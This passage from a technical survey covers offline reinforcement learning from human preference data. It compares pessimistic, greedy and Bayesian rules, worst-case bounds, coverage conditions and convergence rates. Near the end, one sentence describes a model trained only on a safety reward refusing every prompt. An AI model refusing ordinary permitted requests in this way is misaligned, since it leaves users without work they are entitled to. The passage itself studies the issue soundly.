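Whether the learner will get more data also matters. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and then continues to learn from its own choices. With only one round left, an optimistic rule may choose the only untested option, even if good tested options are available. Over many rounds, the learner loses little by testing that option compared with what it gains if the option turns out to be good. The paper's algorithm starts pessimistic, becomes optimistic over time, and performs nearly as well as the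 better of the two rules at any point. An offline learner has no later rounds, which is a reason not to be optimistic, but this alone does not show that it should be pessimistic instead of greedy.

### The worst case over all problems

Xiao and colleagues prove that a worst-case criterion need not favour pessimism. They fix the counts and consider every possible set of mean rewards between 0 and 1. For any rule, the worst expected gap is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all attain this rate up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $|\alpha|$ is not too large.

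The last table shows why. The pessimistic rule does worst when a good option has one record, and the optimistic rule does worst when a bad option has one. An adversary who can choose any rewards can always pick whichever column is worse for the rule. The greedy rule has the lowest maximum in the table, but the theorem ignores constant factors, so it treats 0.15 and 0.47 as equivalent.

They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its gap is many times larger than that of another rule with a good worst-case guarantee. The ratio between the two gaps grows without limit as the amount of data increases. A rule that leans towards one option does well when that option is better and badly when the rewards are reversed.

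The result of Xiao and colleagues seems to contradict that of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who found pessimism to be optimal over a wide range of datasets. Sentenac and colleagues explain that both results are correct because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix a limit on the coverage coefficient, so the best option cannot be arbitrarily rare in the data, while Xiao and colleagues set no such limit.

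Requiring the best option to make up at least a tenth of the records rules out the second column of the table, where the best option has one record out of 10,001. In the remaining column, the pessimistic rule has a gap of 0.003 and the greedy rule 0.15. But if the best option makes up more than half the data, picking the most common option has an error that falls exponentially with the size of the dataset, and the pessimistic rule does not match this.

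The disagreement is therefore about whether to expect the data to contain good options. Xiao and colleagues give one reason to think it often will. Suppose a collector picks $m$ of $A$ options at random and observes only those many times. The pessimistic rule needs at least one good option among them. The optimistic rule needs all the worse options to be among them, which is much less likely. Comparing upper bounds on the gaps, they show that the pessimistic rule has the lower bound with probability at least

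$$1 - \frac{m!\,(A-m)!}{A!}.$$

This is 1/2 when one of two options is well tested, 5/6 when two of four are, and above 99% when five of ten are. In simulations, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule had the smallest actual gap also approached 1 as the number of options grew.

Real data collectors do not pick options at random. If they favour good options, as a competent person or an existing model would, the pessimistic rule does even better. However, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* warns that most promising results for offline methods come from data collected by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy. It argues that relying on such data is unrealistic and biases research towards methods that exploit it, including pessimistic ones.

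### Judging a gap by what the data could reveal

Xiao and colleagues also describe a criterion that does single out pessimism. They divide the gap on each problem by its difficulty, defined as the error in estimating the best option's mean reward when it is already known which option is best. A gap of 0.1 then counts ten times as much when that error is 0.01 as when it is 0.1.

To apply this to the table, we can use the standard error of the best option's mean as a rough measure of difficulty. It is 0.01 when the second option is bad, where the best option has 10,000 records, and 1 when the second option is good.

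| Rule | Gap divided by difficulty, mean 0 | Gap divided by difficulty, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Greedy | 15 | 0.15 |
| Optimistic | 47 | 0.003 |

The pessimistic rule has by far the lowest maximum weighted gap. Xiao and colleagues prove that this gap never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The weighted gaps of the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed that limit, however large the constant.

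This standard is reasonable for someone who thinks a learner should at least make good use of good evidence. But it isn't an independent reason to be cautious about untested options, because it allows large gaps when the best option has little data, which is when pessimism does badly.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, also accept that pessimism may have no special role under the unweighted criterion, but defend it because it gives stronger guarantees relative to well-covered policies. In their setting, the learner acts for $n$ rounds but sees only the rewards of another policy, which picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_B(a)$. The pessimistic learner's total shortfall against a policy that always picks $a^\star$ is at most about $\sqrt{n/\pi_B(a^\star)}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The usual bound for the same method without pessimism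 replaces $\pi_B(a^\star)$ with the probability of the rarest action. If $\pi_B(a^\star)$ is 1/2 and the rarest action has probability 1/1,000, the bound without pessimism is about 22 times larger.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case gap

A learner can also guard against the worst case by minimising its worst-case gap, which decision theorists call worst-case regret.

The example from Jiang and Xie showed that minimizing the worst-case gap can lead to a different choice than maximizing the worst-case reward. Suppose the plausible rewards range from 0.4 to 0.6 for one option and from 0.2 to 0.8 for another. The pessimistic policy picks the first because its worst-case reward is higher. But both options have a worst-case gap of 0.4, because the first could have a reward of 0.4 while the second has 0.8, or the second could have 0.2 while the first has 0.6. Picking each with probability one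 half reduces the worst-case expected gap to 0.2.

More generally, let the plausible rewards of option $i$ run from $L_i$ to $U_i$. With two options that can vary independently, the first has the smaller worst-case gap if

$$U_2 - L_1 < U_1 - L_2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_1 + U_1 > L_2 + U_2.$$

To minimize the worst-case gap to the oracle, a learner choosing between two options should pick the one whose interval has the higher midpoint. If the intervals are symmetric around the estimates, this is the greedy choice, however uncertain either option is. A learner can therefore be greedy as a way of avoiding a large gap, without ignoring the uncertainty.

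In the four-action example, the two criteria lead to different actions after a single misleading vote. With a radius of $2.5/\sqrt{n}$, the plausible values of $\theta_1$ run from about −1.14 to the cap at 1.36. The reward of $a_1$ exceeds that of $a_4$ by $\theta_1$, so the gap could be as large as 1.14 for $a_1$ and 1.36 for $a_4$. A learner that minimises its worst-case gap therefore picks $a_1$ and loses 1.0, while one that maximises its worst-case reward picks $a_4$ and loses nothing. If the first learner may randomise, it picks $a_1$ about 54% of the time, which limits its worst-case expected gap to 0.62.

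The worst-case gap also includes the loss from missing a very good option that nobody has tested. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* reduces this effect by subtracting a term from the gap for each plausible model of the environment. The term is larger when the data contains little information about the best policy under that model. The learner then picks the distribution over policies that minimizes the largest remaining value.

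A third possibility, which FREEHAND uses, is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another method with this criterion. The policy chosen depends on the reference. In the two-option case above, whichever option is the reference is the safe choice, because its improvement over itself is zero while the other could be worse by 0.4.

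### What a Bayesian would do with one vote

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. A risk-neutral learner picks the option with the highest posterior mean reward. Uncertainty about an option affects the choice only through that mean, so the learner applies no separate penalty to options with little data.

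Suppose the prior for $\theta_1$ in the four-action example is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second weight is known to be 0.1. Raters compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ once, and $a_2$ wins. The posterior mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_1 \mid a_2 \text{ wins}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta_1\,\sigma(\theta_1)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\theta_1)]} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(\theta_1)] \approx 0.41,$$

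where the expectations on the right are over the prior. The denominator is one half because the prior is symmetric, and integration by parts turns the numerator into the average slope of the logistic function.

The estimate is much smaller than the greedy learner's 1.36 but still positive. The posterior mean reward is 0.51 for $a_1$ and 0.1 for $a_4$, so the Bayesian learner also picks $a_1$. The vote may still be misleading, since the learner's posterior probability that $\theta_1$ is negative, and hence that $a_4$ is better, is about 32%.

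A single vote is weak evidence, but following it is better on average than ignoring it. Across many problems with $\theta_1$ drawn from the prior and one vote in each, a learner that picks $a_1$ when $a_2$ wins and $a_4$ otherwise has an average gap of about 0.19. A learner that always picks $a_4$, as the pessimistic learner does here in a large dataset, has an average gap of about 0.40.

If we fix $\theta_1$ at −1, its value in the example, and repeat the data collection, the Bayesian learner has an expected gap of 0.27 and the pessimistic learner has a gap of 0. Both calculations are correct. The Bayesian average includes all the problems in which $a_1$ is much better than $a_4$, while the pessimistic guarantee has to hold for each possible reward separately.

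The average is only as reliable as the prior. If the prior for $\theta_1$ were centred on −1 instead of 0, the posterior mean after the same vote would be about −0.41 and the Bayesian would pick $a_4$. A developer who makes many similar decisions and knows how they usually turn out has good reason to follow the Bayesian rule. The case for the pessimistic rule is stronger when the developer faces a single important decision and has no trustworthy prior.

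A Bayesian learner can be risk-averse. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) choose a policy to minimize the level that the gap stays below with high posterior probability, such as 95%. Although this goal is cautious, they prove that penalizing uncertainty can make the result worse even in very simple problems. An uncertain option may have a high reward, so a learner that avoids it risks a large gap.

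In the example, their measure favours $a_1$, as the posterior mean does. After $a_2$ wins, the gap from picking $a_1$ stays below about 1.1 with 95% posterior probability. For $a_4$ the limit is about 1.9, because $\theta_1$ could be large. However, a learner that subtracts even half a posterior standard deviation from each option's mean would pick $a_4$. Petrik and colleagues instead minimise upper bounds on the gap directly, and their method may randomise between options to hedge.

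### Sampling error and changed conditions

All the uncertainty so far comes from having a limited sample. A policy can also fail because conditions change after the data is collected. A learner can guard against each problem by preparing for the worst case in a set of possibilities, but the two sets behave differently as the amount of data grows.

Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, distinguish pessimism from distributional robustness. They use "pessimism" for a penalty on estimates based on few samples. They use "distributional robustness" for choosing the policy whose worst-case performance is best across all environments within a distance $\sigma$ of the one that produced the data (here $\sigma$ is a number, not the logistic function). The penalty shrinks as samples accumulate, while the user chooses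 $\sigma$ to reflect how much the environment might change. Jiang and Xie draw the same distinction. Research on robust decision-making usually takes the set of possible environments as given, while offline learning has to construct it from the data.

Suppose that in the four-action example, tastes may shift after the comparisons are complete, so that the second weight could end up as much as 0.2 below the value that the votes reveal. The worst-case reward of $a_4$ is then $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, even with unlimited data. The reward of $a_3$ is still 0, so the robust policy picks $a_3$ at every dataset size. If tastes don't change, its gap stays at 0.1 no matter how much data is collected. If the weight falls by the full 0.2, $a_3$ is the better choice.

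This kind of robustness does not matter most where data is scarce, because the possible shift is just as large after a million comparisons as after a hundred. With a large dataset, the shift may be the only remaining reason for caution. The learned policy can still converge, but to the policy with the best worst-case performance over the fixed set, which may differ from the oracle policy for the original conditions.

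A learner may need protection against both limited data and a changed test environment. Shi and Chi combine the two for environments with a limited number of states. They replace the standard penalty with a new one because a small error in the estimated environment has a nonlinear effect on the worst case over similar environments. They prove that the learner approaches the best robust policy without data on every state and action. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the combination to more general environments, with a separate layer of pessimism for each problem.

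A set that represents only sampling error can also stop shrinking if the user demands too much certainty. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a policy's average reward by its worst case over a set of radius $\rho$ around the observed data. The chance that this estimate is too high falls roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$ after $T$ observations. If the user accepts a 5% chance, $\rho$ can shrink as about $3/T$. But $\rho$ must stay fixed if the chance is to keep falling exponentially, and the estimate can then remain too low no matter how much data arrives.

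The confidence set for preference data behaves the same way. Its radius contains the term $\log(1/\delta)/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows if $\delta$ is fixed or equal to $1/n$. If the learner sets $\delta = e^{-0.01n}$, the term stays at 0.01. With $C = 1$ in the general formula, the radius is then at least 0.4, because the slope $\gamma$ is at most 1/4. The penalty on $a_4$ therefore never falls below about 0.4, and the learner never picks $a_4$.

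## How fast the gap closes, for single responses and whole trajectories

If the comparisons keep covering the oracle policy and $\delta$ stays fixed, the pessimistic policy's gap is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. Halving that bound takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. The constant can be moderate for single responses, but for comparisons of long trajectories it can be so large that the limit has no practical meaning.

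### Reading the square-root rate

Setting the bound of Zhu and colleagues equal to a target gap $\varepsilon$ and solving for the number of comparisons gives, up to a universal constant,

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{w(\pi^\star)^2\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

When there are many features, the learner needs few extra comparisons to be much more confident. With 768 features, lowering the allowed chance of failure from 5% to one in a million raises $d+\log(1/\delta)$ from 771 to 782, so the learner needs 1.4% more comparisons. With three features, the same change would require almost three times as many comparisons.

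The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features $d$. Moving from the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 to the 12,288 of GPT-3 multiplies it by 16 if nothing else changes. For FREEHAND, the version for general reward classes, the logarithm of the class's size replaces $d$. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the width, so an oracle policy with a width of 10 requires 100 times as many as one with a width of 1.

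Suppose there are 768 features, the width is 1, reward differences are at most 2, and the target gap is 0.1. With the universal constant set to 1, the formula gives about 7 million comparisons. This isn't a forecast, because nobody knows the constant and worst-case bounds are usually loose. For example, if raters rank $K$ responses at a time and the learner fits the full rankings, the bound on the number of rankings contains a factor of $K^4$, or 6,561 for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues think this factor is probably an artifact of their analysis. It disappears from the bound when the learner splits the rankings into pairs, but fitting the full rankings gave the more accurate estimate in their simulations.

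### The matching lower bound

No method can improve the bound's dependence on the width, $d$ or $n$, because Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ (Theorem 3.10), where $\Lambda$ is the largest width allowed for the oracle policy. The theorem requires $d>6$, $\Lambda \ge 2$ and a large enough dataset.

The proof constructs a large family of problems that are hard to distinguish from the data. Each problem has $d/3$ equally common prompts, with three responses per prompt. The features are arranged so that votes on one prompt give no information about another. Raters usually compare $a_2$ with $a_3$, and they compare $a_1$ with $a_3$ in only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of cases. On each prompt, $a_1$ is either better or worse than $a_2$ by a small amount $\Delta$. If two problems differ on a single prompt, only the rare votes between $a_1$ and $a_3$ on that prompt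 can distinguish them.

Suppose the construction has $d=30$, so there are ten prompts, with $\Lambda=10$ and $n=100{,}000$. Each prompt gets 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. If $\Delta = 0.1$, the reward of $a_1$ differs by 0.2 between the two problems in a pair. An estimate from 200 nearly even votes has a standard error of 0.14, so even a learner that knew all the other rewards would choose wrongly on about 24% of prompts, averaged over the family. Each wrong choice lowers the reward by 0.1, so the average gap is about 0.024.

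The theorem allows a new family of problems for each $n$. Four times as many comparisons would make these particular problems easier, but in a family with $\Delta = 0.05$ the learner would again be wrong 24% of the time, and each error would lose half as much reward. In general, $\Delta = \Lambda\sqrt{d/(3n)}$ keeps the error rate constant. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because the comparisons are split among the prompts.

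The lower bound contains no factor for the range of rewards. The rewards in the construction are all close together, so the theorem doesn't show that a wide range must slow learning as much as the upper bound allows.

### Why a wide range of rewards slows learning

If reward differences can reach $R$, the factor $1/\gamma$ in the upper bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}.$$

The bound on the gap is proportional to this factor, so the number of comparisons grows with its square.

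| Largest difference $R$ | Chance that a rater prefers the better response | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons in the bound, relative to $R=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 35 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 5.4 million |

Near-certain preferences carry little information about the size of the reward difference. If raters compare two responses 100 times, they prefer the same one every time with probability 78% if the difference is 6, 97% if it is 8, and almost 100% if it is 20, so a unanimous vote hardly distinguishes these sizes. Differences of 1 and 1.5 are easier to tell apart because they would produce about 73 and 82 wins out of 100.

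The size of a difference matters when the learner has to weigh it against another large difference. Suppose raters nearly always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and a polite answer to a rude one. Whether they would prefer a correct but rude answer to a wrong but polite one depends on which difference is larger, and the learner can't tell that from these votes.

The table overstates the number of votes needed in one respect. The proof assumes that every vote is as noisy as possible, but near-certain votes vary less. If all the compared pairs differ by $R$, the standard error of the estimated difference after $k$ votes is $\sqrt{1/(\gamma k)}$, so the number of votes needed grows with $1/\gamma$ rather than $1/\gamma^2$. Raising $R$ from 2 to 6 then requires 43 times as many votes instead of 1,800 times as many.

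A data collector can further reduce the number of votes needed by pairing responses of similar quality. With $k$ votes, a direct comparison of two responses that differ by 6 gives an estimate with variance $405/k$. Dividing those votes equally among a chain of three comparisons, each with a difference of 2, lowers the variance to about $86/k$. The chain therefore needs less than a quarter as many votes for the same precision, if suitable intermediate responses exist.

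### A clear margin makes convergence exponential

The lower bound describes the hardest problem at each dataset size, but on one fixed problem the gap can close much faster. In the table's example, the learner has a single prompt with two responses and chooses whichever wins the majority of $n$ votes. The table compares a fixed difference of 0.1 between the responses with the hardest difference for each $n$, which is about $1.5/\sqrt n$.

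| Comparisons | Expected gap, difference fixed at 0.1 | Expected gap, hardest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.003 |

The gap falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in the last column. It falls slowly in the middle column until there are enough votes to reliably detect a difference of 0.1, and then exponentially, because the chance of a misleading majority falls exponentially.

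Chen and Tan (2024), in *Order-Optimal Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback*, prove such a result for linear rewards with finitely many prompts and responses. Their algorithm is called RL-LOW, for "locally optimal weights". To estimate the difference in reward between two responses, it combines the observed win rates of other pairs, with weights that make the estimate as precise as possible. It then picks the response that looks best, with no penalty for uncertainty. Its expected gap is at most of order

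$$\exp\!\left(-\,c\,\frac{n}{\Gamma}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is a hardness parameter (they write it as $H$, which stands for the number of steps below).

The hardness depends on how far each inferior response is from the best one and how precisely the data can estimate that distance. It is, roughly, the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{variance of the estimated difference}\times n}{(\text{true difference})^2}$$

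over all prompts and all inferior responses. In the two-response example with a difference of 0.1, the variance is about $4/n$, so $\Gamma$ is about 400. If only 1% of the comparisons tested that difference, $\Gamma$ would be 40,000, and the exponential phase would begin after a hundred times as many comparisons. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound whose exponent matches that of RL-LOW up to a constant, so no method can do much better on these problems.

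RL-LOW needs no pessimism because its hardness $\Gamma$ is finite only when the comparisons determine the difference between the best response and every alternative. This is a stronger requirement than covering the oracle policy. Users can't calculate $\Gamma$ in advance because it depends on the true rewards. For a language model with many nearly tied responses, $\Gamma$ may be so large that no realistic dataset reaches the exponential phase. But choosing a nearly tied response loses little reward, so the gap can be small even before that phase.

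Chen and Tan extend the result to differentially private algorithms and prove that the hardness parameter stays the same in the limit of large $n$. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's vote has only a small effect on the probabilities of the algorithm's outputs, which normally requires adding random noise. The hardness parameter can stay the same because the noise can matter less as the dataset grows. For example, at common privacy settings, the noise added to a vote count has a standard deviation of about five votes, whatever the size of the dataset. With 100 nearly even votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5, and the noise raises it by about 40%. With 10,000 such votes, chance produces a standard deviation of 50, and the same noise raises it by less than 1%.

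### Comparing whole trajectories

Now suppose each comparison is between two trajectories of $H$ steps, and raters judge the total reward. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, the linear analysis of Zhu and colleagues still applies almost unchanged. The sum of the features along a trajectory replaces the features of a single response, and the rate is still $1/\sqrt n$.

Longer trajectories usually widen the range of rewards. If each of $H$ steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by as much as $H$, and $1/\gamma$ grows like $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty. But if the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the range is 1 however many steps the task takes.

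Length also affects coverage, which can mean two different things for trajectories. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that a target policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the recorded trajectories. Let $d^\pi(\tau)$ and $\mu(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a whole trajectory $\tau$. Per-step and per-trajectory coverage are

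$$C_{\text{st}} = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{tr}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

If a task has one state and the data collector takes the target policy's action with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently of the other steps, then $C_{\text{st}} = C$. The collector takes the target policy's action at all $H$ steps with probability $1/C^H$, so $C_{\text{tr}} = C^H$. With $C=2$ and $H=20$, per-step coverage is 2 and per-trajectory coverage is about a million.

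Zhan and colleagues state this exponential difference as a proposition, but per-trajectory coverage is infinite in the dataset they construct to prove it. In one of the starting states, the data covers each step of the target policy, but no recorded trajectory from that state follows the policy from start to finish.

### When per-step coverage is not enough

In offline learning with observed rewards, theorists usually assume only per-step coverage. Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues shows that such coverage can fail completely when the data are comparisons of trajectories, even if the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards. Their example has one state and two actions, and only the last two steps earn any reward. The first reward function gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0 at each of these steps, and the second reverses these values.

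| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total reward, first function | Total reward, second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | one half | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2, a_1$ | one half | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2, a_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so $C_{\text{st}}=2$ for the oracle policy under either function. But every recorded trajectory has a total of 1 under both functions, so raters choose at random in every comparison, and no number of comparisons can show which function is the true one. The best policy for each function earns 2. Any policy's expected totals under the two functions add up to 2, so its two gaps also add up to 2. Every method therefore has a gap of at least 1, half of what the best policy earns, under one of the functions.

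If the learner could observe the reward at each step, a single trajectory would be enough to distinguish the two reward functions. After $a_1, a_2$, for instance, the first function gives 1 and then 0, while the second gives 0 and then 1, so they differ at each step but have the same total. A pessimistic learner can still secure a total of 1 by copying a recorded trajectory, but more comparisons will not help it do better.

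The general theorem covers every limit $C>1$ on $C_{\text{st}}$ and every task length of at least two steps. It gives a lower bound on the gap of order $\min\{C-1,\,1\}$, which does not depend on the number of comparisons.

Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues shows what happens when per-trajectory coverage is at most $C$. The gap can now go to zero, but on some problem it is at least of order

$$\min\left\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}.$$

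In the main construction, a share $1/C$ of the recorded trajectories contain only $a_1$ and the rest contain only $a_2$. The first kind has a slightly higher or lower reward than the second. Only comparisons between the two kinds are informative, and they become rare as $C$ grows. FREEHAND nearly matches the rate because its coverage coefficient is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$ if its reference distribution is the one that produced the data.

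If $C$ is a million, as in the 20-step task, shrinking the gap to 0.1 can take on the order of 100 million comparisons. This worst case assumes that the reward may be any function of the whole trajectory, so the learner can't use partial overlap between trajectories to learn about the one that matters.

Not knowing the environment's dynamics adds less difficulty, because the trajectories show every transition. Zhan and colleagues account for it with a second term in FREEHAND's bound. This term also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and requires only per-step coverage, but it is multiplied by the number of steps and the largest possible total reward.

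### Assumptions that restore per-step coverage

The failure in the table depends on an odd feature of the data. The collector never repeats an action in the last two steps, so its second choice depends on its first. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that per-step coverage is enough under conditions that exclude such data:

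- The total reward is the sum of a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, which depends only on that step's state and action.
- Both trajectories in each comparison come independently from the same Markov policy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the current step and state.
- The learner's class of reward functions contains the true one.
- The learner's class of value functions can represent the long-run values it has to estimate. It must also be (approximately) complete: starting from any function in the class, adding a candidate reward to the expected value of the next state gives another function in the class.

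A Markov policy could not have produced the data in the table. In a one-state task its choices at different steps are independent, so if each action has probability one half at both steps, all four trajectories appear equally often. Comparisons of $a_1,a_1$ with $a_2,a_2$ would then reveal which reward function is true.

The same independence removes the exponential factor in the 20-step example. Let $e_h$ be the error in the estimated reward at step $h$. For independent choices,

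$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h\Big) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{Var}(e_h),$$

so errors at different steps can't systematically cancel. An estimate that predicts the differences between recorded trajectories well must also be accurate about the difference between actions at each step. With two equally likely actions and 20 steps, the square of FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is then at most $H/2 = 10$. Without the assumption that rewards add up, the only general limit is $C_{\text{tr}}$, about a million.

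For tasks with many states, Ren and Xie bound the gap by a quantity whose leading term is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{st}}}{n}},$$

multiplied by constants for the preference model. They treat these constants as fixed. The constants depend on how the model behaves for total rewards between 0 and $H$, so the exponential cost of a wide reward range may still be present in them. The result removes $C^H$ from the coverage term, which is a separate source of exponential growth.

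For numerical labels, where each trajectory comes with a noisy score for its total reward, Ren and Xie measure more exactly how much extra data is needed when only totals are judged. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when per-step coverage is constant, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With rewards observed at every step, the best known lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The $H^4$ lower bound comes from a deterministic chain with two actions and good coverage, so Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

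Additive rewards are essential to this picture. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, so the total is a product instead of a sum. Even with deterministic transitions and per-step coverage of at most 2, any learner that sees $n$ success labels has a worst-case expected gap of at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Getting the gap below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps and more than 270 billion for 40 steps. Almost every recorded trajectory fails somewhere, and a failure label doesn't show where. These labels are scores rather than comparisons, but a rater would find two failed trajectories just as hard to tell apart.

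Kang and Oh's Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), a game between a policy and a reward model, also has a finite-sample guarantee. The guarantee assumes bounded per-trajectory coverage, which can grow as $C^H$. APPO therefore makes the computation easier but does not weaken the coverage requirement as Ren and Xie do.

In each round of the game, the adversary looks for rewards that make the current policy look bad relative to the recorded behaviour. It pays a penalty for departing from the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$. For a candidate reward $r$, the penalty is proportional to

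$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\{r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\}-\{\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\}\big|\Big].$$

The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high value under the adversary's model, and the final policy is an average over rounds. Kang and Oh considered using the loss in likelihood as the penalty, which would be closer to FREEHAND, but argue it would not guarantee efficient learning in this game.

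Their penalty depends on the votes only through $\hat r$, so the learner can estimate it from trajectories that nobody has compared. These trajectories also show how the environment responds to actions. They can't replace votes for estimating the reward, but they are usually cheaper to collect.

### Comparing single actions by their long-run value

Raters can also judge one step at a time. They see a state and two possible actions, and compare the actions by their optimal action value, $Q^\star(s,a)$, which is the total reward that would follow an action if all later decisions were optimal. A chess player who prefers one move to another makes this kind of judgment.

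If the comparisons cover all the relevant features, the learner can estimate $Q^\star$ by maximum likelihood and act greedily. Zhu and colleagues explain that pessimism is hard to add when coverage is poor. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of each policy it might follow, but the comparisons only support bounds on $Q^\star$, which is the value of an action when every later action is optimal.

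For example, suppose moving left leads to a state where one of ten actions earns 10 and the others earn 0, while moving right earns 6 for certain. Raters who know the best continuation prefer left, and their votes may establish that the optimal value of moving left is at least 9. If the data doesn't show which of the ten actions to take next, a learner that moves left and picks one at random earns 1 on average. The lower bound of 9 is correct for $Q^\star$ but far too high for the policy the learner can carry out. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a provable pessimistic method for such comparisons as an open problem.

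Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the greedy rule and assuming that near-ties are rare. Under the oracle policy, the probability that an inferior action comes within $\alpha$ of the best one must be at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$, for some $\alpha_0 > 0$. The bound on the gap then shrinks as

$$n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}.$$

The rate is $n^{-1/3}$ when $\beta = 1$, which is slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$ reached when $\beta = 2$. It approaches $1/n$ as $\beta$ goes to infinity, where every inferior action is worse by a fixed margin.

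The data needs to cover only the states that the oracle policy visits. In those states, it must cover the alternatives as well as the best action, because a greedy learner could otherwise overrate an alternative. The bound is also proportional to the number of actions. That may be acceptable for a robot with ten possible moves, but not for a language model if every possible response counts as an action.

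Comparing actions can also reduce the effect of a wide reward range. Two trajectories of 100 steps may differ by nearly 100 in total reward, while one poor action followed by optimal play may lower the total by only 1 or 2. The factor corresponding to $1/\gamma$ then depends on the smaller range, so it need not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback: Learning Dynamic Choices via Pessimism* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses data on a person's own choices during a task instead of comparisons. It models those choices with a dynamic discrete choice model from econometrics, in which people look ahead but choose imperfectly, taking actions with higher long-run value more often. The method then recovers the rewards behind those long-run values, which makes pessimism possible.

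The method first estimates the person's choice probabilities and action values by maximum likelihood. It then calculates the reward of each step by subtracting the expected value of what follows from the value of the action. With these rewards, the learner can put a lower bound on the value of any policy, so the last stage is ordinary pessimistic planning. The guarantee requires the data to cover only the optimal policy.

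Their bound contains a factor exponential in $H$, for much the same reason as the bounds for trajectory comparisons. The long-run values of two actions can differ by as much as the number of remaining steps, and people rarely take actions that are much worse than the alternatives. If the values differ by 10, a person following this model picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so even a large dataset contains few examples for estimating how much worse it is.

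## When staying near a reference policy is part of the goal

So far the gap has been a difference in true reward alone. Developers of language models usually optimise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. This penalty changes the oracle policy and makes the gap to the new oracle close at a rate of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. A greedy learner can also reach this rate, though sometimes only with an enormous dataset.

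*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as part of the goal, as well as a safeguard against errors. A policy that only maximises reward typically gives one fixed answer to each prompt and loses the variety of the original model. If the reward is for safety, it may refuse every prompt.

### The penalised oracle

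Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The penalised objective is

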